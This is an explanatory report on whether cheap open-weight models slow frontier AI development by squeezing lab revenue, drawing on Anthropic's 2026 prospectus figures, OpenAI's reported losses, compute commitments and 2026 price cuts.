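# Commercial revenue, investor funding and the race to transformative AI

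## How could cheap open models slow the race to transformative AI?

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic are the leading laboratories whose main business is selling access to their models. Google and Meta also train large models but earn most of their money from other businesses. Training is expensive, and a laboratory has to pay for it before it has anything to sell. Some investors hope for transformative AI as well as a good software business. Transformative AI would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

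Several companies, most of them Chinese, let anyone download cheaper models that do much of the same work as the leading ones. In July 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether this slows progress at the frontier. One side argues that cheap models reduce the income that pays for training, while the other argues that investors will pay for training regardless of income.

### What laboratories sell, and what it costs them

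Laboratories sell access in two main ways. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee to use a model through an app: Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, gives a range of $20 to $200 for the main products. Business customers more often use an API, an interface through which their own software sends requests to the model, and pay per token, a small unit of text. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million tokens of output for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*

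Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that encode what it learned. Any firm with suitable hardware can then run the model or sell access to it. The July dispute was about Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026, priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

An open-weight model is free to download, but running it costs money. Thompson distinguishes serving cost from research spending. Serving cost is the cost of the computing that answers paying customers' requests, and it grows with sales. If it takes 50 cents of computing to earn a dollar, $100 million of revenue brings $50 million of serving cost. Research spending doesn't depend on how well the product sells. Much of it goes to research compute, the computing a laboratory uses for training, experiments and its own internal work. A firm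 that hosts somebody else's open-weight model has serving costs but never had to pay for the training run.

Competing for customers differs from racing to transformative AI because a company can win customers with last year's model if the price is low enough, while in the race it has to be ahead. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the AI race as a game in which each player's payoff is its own scientific progress minus that of its best rival. The payoff doesn't include revenue, so a price war wouldn't change any player's behaviour in the game. Real laboratories compete in both ways at once and pay for the race partly with revenue from customers.

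Slowing the race would delay transformative AI, but it would not necessarily give the leader more room to pause for safety work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), arguing that openness could bring competitors closer together, so that a leader could no longer pause without losing its lead. That could happen even if openness also reduced investment.

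### The funding-cut argument

The argument that open models slow the race by reducing the money for training has five steps.

1. Open models cap the prices that frontier laboratories can charge.
2. Lower prices cut the sales surplus, which is the revenue left after serving cost and the costs of selling, such as marketing and partner fees.
3. A smaller surplus leaves less for research compute.
4. No other funder fills the gap.
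5. Less research compute means slower progress towards transformative AI.

Cheap open models limit what frontier labs can charge because customers can switch to them. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson draws on the economics of contestable markets, in which even a dominant seller keeps prices down if buyers have a cheap and credible alternative. He says hosted open-weight models generally cost less than 10% of the frontier price per token. But per-token prices exaggerate the pressure on frontier labs, because models differ in how many tokens they need. The venture firm Wing estimates in *Kimi* that K3 cost $0.94 per benchmark task, compared with $0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.31 for xAI's Grok 4.5.

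How far prices might fall depends on cost structure. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who expects businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs to compete prices down to marginal cost unless a few firms control the market. Cahn was writing about renting out computing, but selling access to models also has high fixed costs and low marginal costs. Cahn draws a comparison with airlines, which, according to Dubach, earned a net margin of 0.8% between 1945 and 2000.

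Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, popularized this conclusion. In a post on X of July 17, 2026, which onusoz (2026) reposted in full, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending, chiefly on data centres and chips. The post gives no figures and hardly any reasoning for this claim. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball, when pressed by critics, said open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones do, but the incentive to spend billions on the next training run disappears if a free rival soon matches every leading model. Neil Chilson, one of those critics, answered that putting AI to use is also a form of acceleration. His objection is about which kind of speed matters and doesn't dispute Ball's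 claim that open models slow the development of leading models. Others pointed out that Ball works for a company that open models undercut.

In June, Ball wrote that laboratories recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was complaining about government delays to releases, but an open-weight model that catches up quickly also shortens this period by bringing competition sooner. Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six.

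Nathan Lambert gives the fullest version of the argument in *Kimi K3*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that strong open models sharply reduce the margins that closed laboratories can earn. Lower margins leave the laboratories less profit to reinvest, and they lead investors to lower their estimates of what the laboratories will eventually be worth, which hurts later fundraising. Lambert writes that these effects "will slow timelines to the most transformative AI models". He welcomes the delay but does not think it will be drastic, and he still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the most valuable companies in the world. Mowshowitz agrees that open models reduce the financial reward for innovation, but he notes that they also let everyone build on everyone else's work. He thinks the lost reward would probably outweigh this benefit if a rule forced all frontier models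 to be open.

*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024), a LessWrong post, assumes that an AI model that cost x to train is worth f(x) per day to each customer. If the best open model cost x and a single closed laboratory has a better model that cost y, each customer will pay at most f(y) − f(x) per day for the better model. With n customers over m days, the laboratory can earn up to n × m × (f(y) − f(x)), which falls as the open model improves.

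A free open model that is worse than a laboratory's current model reduces the laboratory's income, but not the extra income it would gain by training a better model. Suppose the current model is worth $10 a day to a customer, a planned upgrade $14, and the open model $6. The laboratory can charge $4 now and $8 after the upgrade, a gain of $4. If the open model improves to $8, those charges drop to $2 and $6, but the upgrade still adds $4. The gain shrinks only when the open model overtakes the laboratory's current one. If the open model is worth $12, for example, the laboratory earns nothing without the upgrade and $2 with it, so it has less incentive to train the next model.

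The model ignores serving cost and competition among closed laboratories, and its author lists several other omissions, but it helps answer one popular objection. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) argues that Ball's position is inconsistent: if frontier models are valuable, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch, the models were not worth the premium. But an AI model can be worth $10 a day to its users while its maker collects only $2. Stout also says that customers switching would be competition working as it should. That may be true, but it would still leave less money for frontier models.

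The full argument, from open-model prices to a later arrival of transformative AI, comes from informal writing: a social-media post, newsletters and a forum essay. Academic work covers parts of it. Bostrom's peer-reviewed paper draws on an idea in economics, going back to Joseph Schumpeter, that temporary monopoly profits pay for innovation. Bostrom thought that research spending might fall if openness removed those profits, but he also listed reasons for firms to keep innovating. For example, copying takes time, and an inventor may own something else that the invention makes more valuable. Openness would also reduce duplicated work. He concluded that no general answer was possible. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) deals only with margins, and warns that a firm that depends heavily on selling the model itself may lose its margins before it has built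 up other advantages.

### The investor-funding reply

The reply is that investors pay for frontier training because of what transformative AI might be worth, whatever present margins are. Someone who takes this view can accept that open models cap prices, that the surplus shrinks and that progress depends on compute, but rejects the fourth step, that no other funder makes up the shortfall.

The effect of cheap open models on investment in a laboratory depends on whether they only trail its models or are expected to overtake them between releases. If they only trail, investors can expect as much extra revenue from its next model as before, so those who care only about ordinary profit have the same reason to finance it, whether or not they believe in transformative AI. If investors expect open models to overtake the laboratory between releases, the commercial return falls, and only people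 who expect a much larger payoff later, or who want the result for some other reason, will keep funding it.

Several sources suggest reasons why cheap open models might not slow the race much, or might not do so soon. One commenter on jessicata's post said that founders are heavily biased towards believing in their own success, so it will take "quite a while" before poor profit prospects slow training, and an open rival may spur them on in the meantime. Founders still need funding, however, so this is better evidence that a slowdown would be delayed than that it wouldn't happen. Another commenter suggested that a government might believe that the first country to open a large enough lead wins everything, in which case low margins would hardly matter to it. Lambert, in Interconnects, expects American companies to keep making the best models, partly because the United States has larger capital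 markets that are willing to invest in AI. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) attributes much of the current spending to an "arms race narrative". If that is correct, rivalry supports budgets that sales alone might not.

### The laboratory's budget

Both positions fit into one piece of accounting. Leaving aside cash saved from earlier years,

**money for research compute = (revenue − serving cost − selling cost) + new equity + borrowing + transfers from an owner's other businesses − other costs**

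or, in symbols, C = (R − S − M) + E + B + T − O. The bracket is the sales surplus. New equity is money from investors who buy newly issued shares. Transfers matter for a laboratory such as Google's, which can draw on advertising profits. Other costs include salaries and data.

An invented example shows how the terms interact. In every row, selling cost is 10 and other costs are 30. "Outside money" is the sum of equity, borrowing and transfers.

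| Case | Revenue | Serving cost | Sales surplus | Outside money | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Prices fall 20%, use unchanged | 80 | 40 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Prices fall 20%, use rises 25% | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| Prices fall 20%, use rises 50% | 120 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Prices fall 20%, use unchanged, funders add 20 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
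| Prices fall 20%, use unchanged, funders withdraw 10 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

Thompson's main objection to the panic over K3, made in Stratechery, is a prediction that demand will grow so fast that laboratories can make up in volume what they lose in price, once they have enough computing to serve everyone. If the price elasticity of demand (how strongly use responds to price) is 1, a price cut leaves revenue unchanged, but the research budget still shrinks because the additional use requires additional chips. The rows in which use rises show that a 20% price cut needs 50% more use before the surplus recovers. Laboratories could also recover the surplus by making models cheaper to run. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, who thinks competition speeds up innovation, points to a 50% cut in OpenAI's cost of running its models. In the example, a cut of that size would cancel the price cut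 completely, at least until hosts of open models made similar savings and lowered their prices again.

The last two rows cover the dispute over investors. If outside funders replace a share *a* of the lost surplus, the research budget falls by (1 − *a*) times the loss. At *a* = 1 the investor-funding reply is entirely right, and at *a* = 0 the laboratory bears the full loss. But *a* can also be negative, which is Lambert's second effect. Low prices reduce today's surplus, and they also reduce expected profits if investors take them as a sign that prices will stay low for years. A laboratory that sells $10 billion of new shares when investors value it at $90 billion before the sale gives up 10% of the company. At a valuation of $40 billion it gives up 20% to raise the same sum. Existing owners may then prefer to raise less, so outside funding can fall just when the laboratory most needs it.

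### Observations that would tell them apart

No one can look up the value of *a*, but the two positions lead to different expectations about events that outsiders can at least partly see.

- **The terms on which laboratories raise money.** If investors care about margins, laboratories with weak ones should raise smaller sums, at lower valuations or with stricter conditions. Weak margins often go with weak models, so the useful comparisons are between laboratories of similar capability, or within one laboratory before and after its margins change.
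- **Money for laboratories with little or no revenue.** Large rounds for such companies show that investors will pay ahead of sales. They do not show that investors are paying for transformative AI, since a backer may simply expect ordinary profits later.
- **What a laboratory cuts when sales disappoint.** On the funding-cut argument, training runs shrink or slip. On the investor-funding reply, the laboratory raises more money, or saves on marketing and hiring, and the research budget holds.
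- **Research compute as distinct from capital spending.** Wing considers K3 good news for sellers of computing, because open-weight models also need chips to run on. Data-centre spending could therefore keep rising, contrary to Ball's wording, while the amount that goes into frontier training falls.
- **The behaviour of rich owners and governments.** If they spend more on frontier training as margins on selling models fall, something other than those margins is driving them. If they cut back along with the independent laboratories, the case for the fourth step becomes much stronger.

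## Do sales already pay for frontier training?

Anthropic's sales almost paid for its training in 2026, while OpenAI's fell well short. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year came to 96% of its operating costs, which include all the computing it used for research. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter covered about half of its costs. But Anthropic has ordered much more computing than its present sales could pay for.

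The figures for Anthropic come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It is dated October 26, and Anthropic added unaudited third-quarter accounts a week later. OpenAI has not listed its shares. Its 2026 figures come from press reports of what it told investors and are much less detailed.

### One dollar of Anthropic's revenue

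Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while its serving cost rose only from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Its total compute cost in the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Anthropic does not publish how much of that went to research, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, its family of models. The estimate subtracts serving cost and at most $640 million for free use of Claude from the total.

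Anthropic spent another $3.2 billion on selling, up from $120 million a year earlier. Most of the increase went to partner fees, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest.

The table shows where each dollar of revenue went, in rounded cents. "Other costs" is the remainder not itemized in the published figures, including salaries and administration.

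| Cents per dollar of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | 88 | 15 |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | 10 | 20 |
| Sales surplus | 2 | 66 |
| Research compute, at least | 103 | 36 |
| Other costs, at most | 79 | 34 |
| Operating loss | 181 | 4 |

In early 2025, Anthropic kept 2 cents of each dollar of sales after serving and selling costs, and spent at least $1.03 per dollar of sales on research compute. Investors paid for practically all of that compute. A year later, sales left about $10.7 billion after the same costs, enough to pay for research compute with more than $4 billion to spare. Salaries and other costs exceeded that remainder, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

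Anthropic needed even less outside money than that small loss suggests. About $2.3 billion of its costs were stock-based pay and charitable contributions, most of which used no cash. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the half-year and that capital spending took $482 million. So in cash terms, sales paid for everything, including training, and left about $3.45 billion. Capital spending was low partly because other companies buy the chips and rent them to Anthropic.

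The 85% gross margin is less reliable than the operating loss because it depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between serving, training and research. The company runs its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. If $1 billion of the research cost belonged to serving, the gross margin would be six percentage points lower and the operating loss would be the same. The margin also partly reflects a shortage of computing. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had, and Tom's Hardware suggests that serving costs stayed low partly because the company could not supply everyone.

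The research initially depended on money from investors, or the expectation of more, although sales grew in time to pay the bills. Anthropic usually books computing 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it would have ordered much of the capacity it used in early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Sales left almost no surplus in that period, so they could not have backed those orders.

### Why the reported loss was $80.7 billion

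Anthropic's net loss for the same half-year was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss. A change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the net loss.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender puts in $1 billion under a note that converts into 1% of the company. The note is worth $1 billion when the company is worth $100 billion, and $3 billion if the company's value rises to $300 billion. Because the company owes the note to the lender, it must record the extra $2 billion as a loss under accounting rules, although it has paid nothing. The other shareholders bear the cost when the note converts, because each of them then owns a smaller share.

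This kind of loss grows when investors become more optimistic. Hindustan Times reports that the charge rose with Anthropic's valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion the next year and $34.3 billion the year after that. The charge did not reduce the money available for training. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes have in effect already converted.

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104.0 billion, including $94.3 billion from revaluation. *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026) attributes most of the rest to $10.4 billion of other expenses, mainly from the way Anthropic has to account for financing agreements with its partners. The operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion. Interest on Anthropic's cash offset some of these charges, and *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s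 business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) puts that interest at more than $1 billion in the first half alone.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion of capital since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. So in that time it had spent only about $9 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources.

### Compute bought 12 to 18 months ahead

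Booking computing so far in advance makes margins swing with sales. A laboratory that expects $100 million of sales next year might order $60 million of computing to cover both serving and research. If sales reach $200 million, it still pays $60 million, so computing costs 30 cents per dollar of sales instead of 60. It can serve the extra customers, up to a point, by running its chips at fuller load or by taking some away from research. If sales reach only $50 million, the computing bill exceeds its entire revenue.

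Anthropic's results up to mid-2026 look like a large, pleasant surprise of this kind. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the company links the rise to capacity it had bought well ahead. Part of the 2026 margin therefore arose because Anthropic underestimated demand, so the margin is not a safe guide to what the company will earn once its compute orders have caught up.

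Amodei has described the opposite error of buying too much computing. In a podcast early in 2026, he said that a laboratory could go bankrupt if it bought computing for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold, or if the growth came a year late, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which compounds to about 4.6 times a year, slightly below the fivefold growth in his example. Yet Anthropic was short of computing, so it had evidently not ordered enough for tenfold growth.

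Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. The company's explanation, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, was that it had spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches donations. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, attributes the short-notice buying to higher demand than Anthropic had expected.

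*Anthropic* (2026), a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the quarter's compute bill at $9.86 billion. The short-term purchases made up half of that. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72. Anthropic has not published how much extra it paid for the short-term capacity. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost about $1.7 billion less, and the quarter would have ended with an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

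Sacra warns that revenue per compute dollar does not show gross margin, because the compute bill includes research. The ratio does allow a stricter test of whether sales pay for training. After paying for every chip it used in the third quarter, for customers and research, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left for partners, staff and everything else, up from about $6.0 billion in the second quarter. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit.

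Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable contributions, also rose, from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that price reductions and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, much less than the short-term computing cost.

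Margins may stay under pressure for a while. Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

A laboratory that is short of chips must also divide them between serving customers and training its next model, and money alone can't remove that trade-off within the same quarter. If some customers left for an open-weight model, the laboratory would lose revenue but could immediately use the freed chips for research. The lost income would only hurt training later, when the laboratory had to pay for new capacity.

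### OpenAI still depends on outside money

OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about $10 billion. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, based on documents given to investors, that its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. It did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to CNA's *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion*.

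*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The figures are second-hand, taken from reporting by the writer Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified.

| | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
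|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2bn | $3.3bn | 36% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $10.6bn | 109% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | 97% |
| OpenAI, full year 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | 38% |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 (adjusted) | $6.7bn | $16.8bn | 40% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 (adjusted) | $10.0bn | $20.9bn | 48% |

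News reports often compare OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion with Anthropic's unadjusted $567 million. Adjusted figures usually leave out stock-based pay. On Anthropic's own adjusted measure, its revenue covered about 117% of its third-quarter costs, so the real gap between the companies is wider than the table shows.

Revenue covered a larger share of OpenAI's costs in the later of the two quarters, but the shortfall still grew, because costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. OpenAI made up the shortfall with outside money, newly raised or saved from earlier rounds.

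The published figures do not break down OpenAI's costs, so they do not show whether it has a sales surplus. It has one if serving paying customers and selling to them accounted for less than $10 billion of the $20.9 billion. At Anthropic, those two items were a third of operating costs in the first half of 2026. The same share at OpenAI would leave a surplus of about $3 billion a quarter, far too little to pay for the rest of its spending.

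OpenAI also serves many people who pay nothing. About 100 million ChatGPT customers pay, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). So a large part of OpenAI's loss may come from free use rather than training. The company has introduced advertising, which it expects to improve its margins.

Some reports make OpenAI's sales look much larger than $10 billion a quarter, which is $40 billion a year. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives run rates of about $50 billion at the end of September, as OpenAI told investors, and $70 billion, according to another report.

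The $50 billion figure is consistent with the reported total for the quarter if sales grew quickly over those three months. It implies revenue of about $4.2 billion in September, so July and August would need to have brought in roughly $2.6 billion and $3.3 billion to reach that total.

The $70 billion figure is too high to be September's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI earned about $2.2 billion in an average month of the second quarter. Even if July and August were no better, September could have brought in only about $5.5 billion, or $66 billion a year. The figure may come from scaling up a single strong week or counting revenue differently, but Gulf News does not explain the difference. The two run rates conflict, and the quarterly revenue better indicates what OpenAI had available to spend.

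Anthropic's figures are easier to reconcile. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives run rates of $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, while annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Comparisons between the two companies still need care because, according to Gulf News, they have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic treats partner fees as a cost, so its revenue includes the cut that cloud companies keep. Recording only what partners pass on would lower reported revenue but leave the loss unchanged.

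### A model can pay for itself while the laboratory loses money

An AI company can lose money even when its models are profitable. In a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Amodei gave a simplified account of lab finances in which each model earns back what it cost, while the company loses money on training the next one.

In this invented example, each model earns a sales surplus of twice its training cost in the year after training, and each new model costs four times as much to train as the last. The laboratory stops increasing its training budget in the fourth year. Amounts are in billions of dollars and exclude other costs.

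| Year | Surplus from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | +16 |

Even if every model earns twice its training cost, a laboratory's losses can grow each year until its training budget stops growing. If a model returns *m* times its training cost and the next model costs *g* times as much to train, the year's profit is (*m* − *g*) times the earlier model's training cost, so the laboratory loses money whenever *g* is larger than *m*.

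Sales then pay for a fraction *m*/*g* of the new training bill, or half in the example. If cheap competitors cut *m* from 2 to 1.5, sales pay for only 37.5% of the bill, and the laboratory needs $10 billion from outside in the third year instead of $8 billion. A laboratory that can't raise outside money has to keep *g* at or below *m*, so lower margins directly limit how fast its training budget can grow.

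Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of both numbers. It spent between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion on research compute in the first half of 2025, and its sales surplus a year later was $10.7 billion, so *m* was 8 or 9. Research compute grew about fivefold over the same year, so *g* was about 5. Because *m* was so far above *g*, Anthropic could expand its research compute very quickly and still come close to breaking even. OpenAI does not publish the figures needed for a similar estimate.

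An *m* of 8 or 9 is too generous, though. Research in early 2025 was only one source of the following year's sales, along with later work, marketing and scarce computing. Amodei's method also treats the next model as optional. Customers may leave within months if a laboratory stops improving its models, so some of its spending on the next model is a cost of keeping the revenue from this one. If a laboratory stopped training, as in the fourth year of the example, its profits might not last long.

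The account helps interpret losses like OpenAI's. A laboratory can lose $10.9 billion in a quarter because its models are unprofitable, or because they are profitable but it is training a far more expensive model. Investors would have ordinary commercial reasons to finance the second kind of loss. Without a breakdown of OpenAI's costs, outsiders cannot tell how much of its loss is of each kind.

### What Anthropic has ordered

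A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, often payable whether or not the laboratory uses it. Anthropic's commitments are far larger than what it now spends on compute. Tom's Hardware estimated in October that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $46 billion at an annual rate.

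Tom's Hardware divides each contract's value evenly over its term, except for the deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which it counts at the full monthly rate of about $3.1 billion. That deal makes up more than a third of the $103 billion estimate, and Anthropic can leave it at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic has since raised its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, which adds about $1 billion a year.

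The gap between sales and orders has narrowed quickly. The $103 billion in orders was more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue, but only 1.3 times its run rate at the end of October.

But revenue also has to pay for things other than computing. In the third quarter Anthropic came close to breaking even with revenue of 1.72 times its compute bill. At that ratio, $103 billion of computing would require about $177 billion of revenue a year, more than double October's run rate. Less revenue could be enough if salaries and other costs grew more slowly than sales. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

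Anthropic's November filing put its total purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $451.6 billion, including that first year's payments, is due before the end of 2030, so payments from October 2027 through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. The remaining commitments run as late as 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements without fixed dollar amounts.

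At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet recorded, about 1.5% of what it had committed to spend. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers can cut their spending at any time.

How worrying this is depends on why growth slowed in the third quarter. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to meet its commitments. Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown on Anthropic having weaker models than its competitors and a contentious policy on keeping customers' data. He expected growth to pick up again.

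The October figures give him some support. Sacra estimates the July run rate at $65 billion, so it rose by about 9% in the two months to the end of September and then by 14% in October alone. One month is limited evidence, but such fast growth would be unlikely in a saturated market.

If Anthropic's growth did stop, a rough calculation suggests that the $131.9 billion it held at the end of September would last until late 2029, even without the proceeds of its November share sale. The calculation assumes that revenue stays at $81 billion a year, selling costs stay at 20% of revenue, and cash costs other than computing stay at about $6 billion a year, their rate in the first half of 2026. Revenue would then fall about $12 billion short of cash costs in the year to September 2027, and nearly $60 billion a year short after that.

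## How far have open models cut what frontier laboratories earn?

Open models helped push down prices in 2026, mostly for the laboratories' cheaper products, but by the autumn the visible loss of revenue was still small. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, equal to 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. At the old prices and the same volume of sales, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Some of that $600 million reflects competition with OpenAI and Google, but the figure also leaves out the sales Anthropic lost when customers moved work to open models.

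### The price ceiling

When an open model can do a task, a customer will pay a laboratory at most the open model's price plus whatever the laboratory's better quality is worth to that customer:

**highest price for a task = open model's price + value of the quality lead**

Suppose a software firm uses AI to fix bugs, and each failed attempt costs it $50 of an engineer's time. An open model costs 50 cents per attempt and fails 10% of the time, while a laboratory's model fails 6% of the time. The laboratory's model saves the firm an average of $2 of engineer time per attempt, so the laboratory can charge up to $2.50 per attempt, five times the open model's price.

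Suppose a shop uses AI to sort emails. The open model costs 1 cent per email and gets 2% wrong, the laboratory's model gets 1% wrong, and correcting a mistake costs 10 cents. The laboratory's model therefore saves the shop an average of a tenth of a cent per email in corrections, so the laboratory can charge no more than 1.1 cents per email.

Frontier laboratories' margins fall first on tasks that open models do well. Open models tend to be cheap because many firms can host the same model and undercut one another. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found more than 20 providers serving some open models.

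A laboratory can't set a separate price for every customer, so it sells several models at different prices. *How should AI be priced?*, a theoretical paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, examines what happens when a cheap open model enters such a market. Customers who get little value from AI switch to the open model, and those who get the most stay with the premium product. The closed firm's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers.

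Past prices roughly fit this account. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that between 2020 and 2026 token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Flagship prices did not fall steadily. Du also found that the decline sped up after May 2024 and attributes this to competition, but a test for a break in the trend can only show that the trend changed, not why.

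Prices for flagship models stay high because laboratories keep replacing those models with new ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. On that estimate, a closed model loses its quality lead about four months after release, and the laboratory needs a new model to keep charging a premium.

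Most sales happen early in a model's life, though. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus came from models less than six months old. Developers switch models even faster on Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes their requests on to many laboratories' models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that a typical model there peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. So a laboratory can earn much of a model's revenue before an open rival catches up.

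When a customer changes models, the laboratory has to win that customer again. Vercel found that six in ten teams that changed models also changed laboratories, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI made the largest price cut, three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models. Sol is the most capable of the three, Terra is in the middle and Luna is the cheapest. Anthropic's closest equivalents at the time were Opus and Sonnet, which ranked below its more expensive model, Fable. Prices in the table are per million tokens.

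| Date | Model | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% cut | Input $1 to $0.20, output $6 to $1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% cut | Input $2.50 to $2, output $15 to $12 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Input $5, output $30 |
| By August 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Planned increase dropped | Output $10 |
| September | Claude Opus | 20% cut | Input $4 for Opus 5.5 |

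The launch prices come from Willison and the new ones from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported the cancelled Sonnet price increase, which is easy to miss because no price index records it as a cut.

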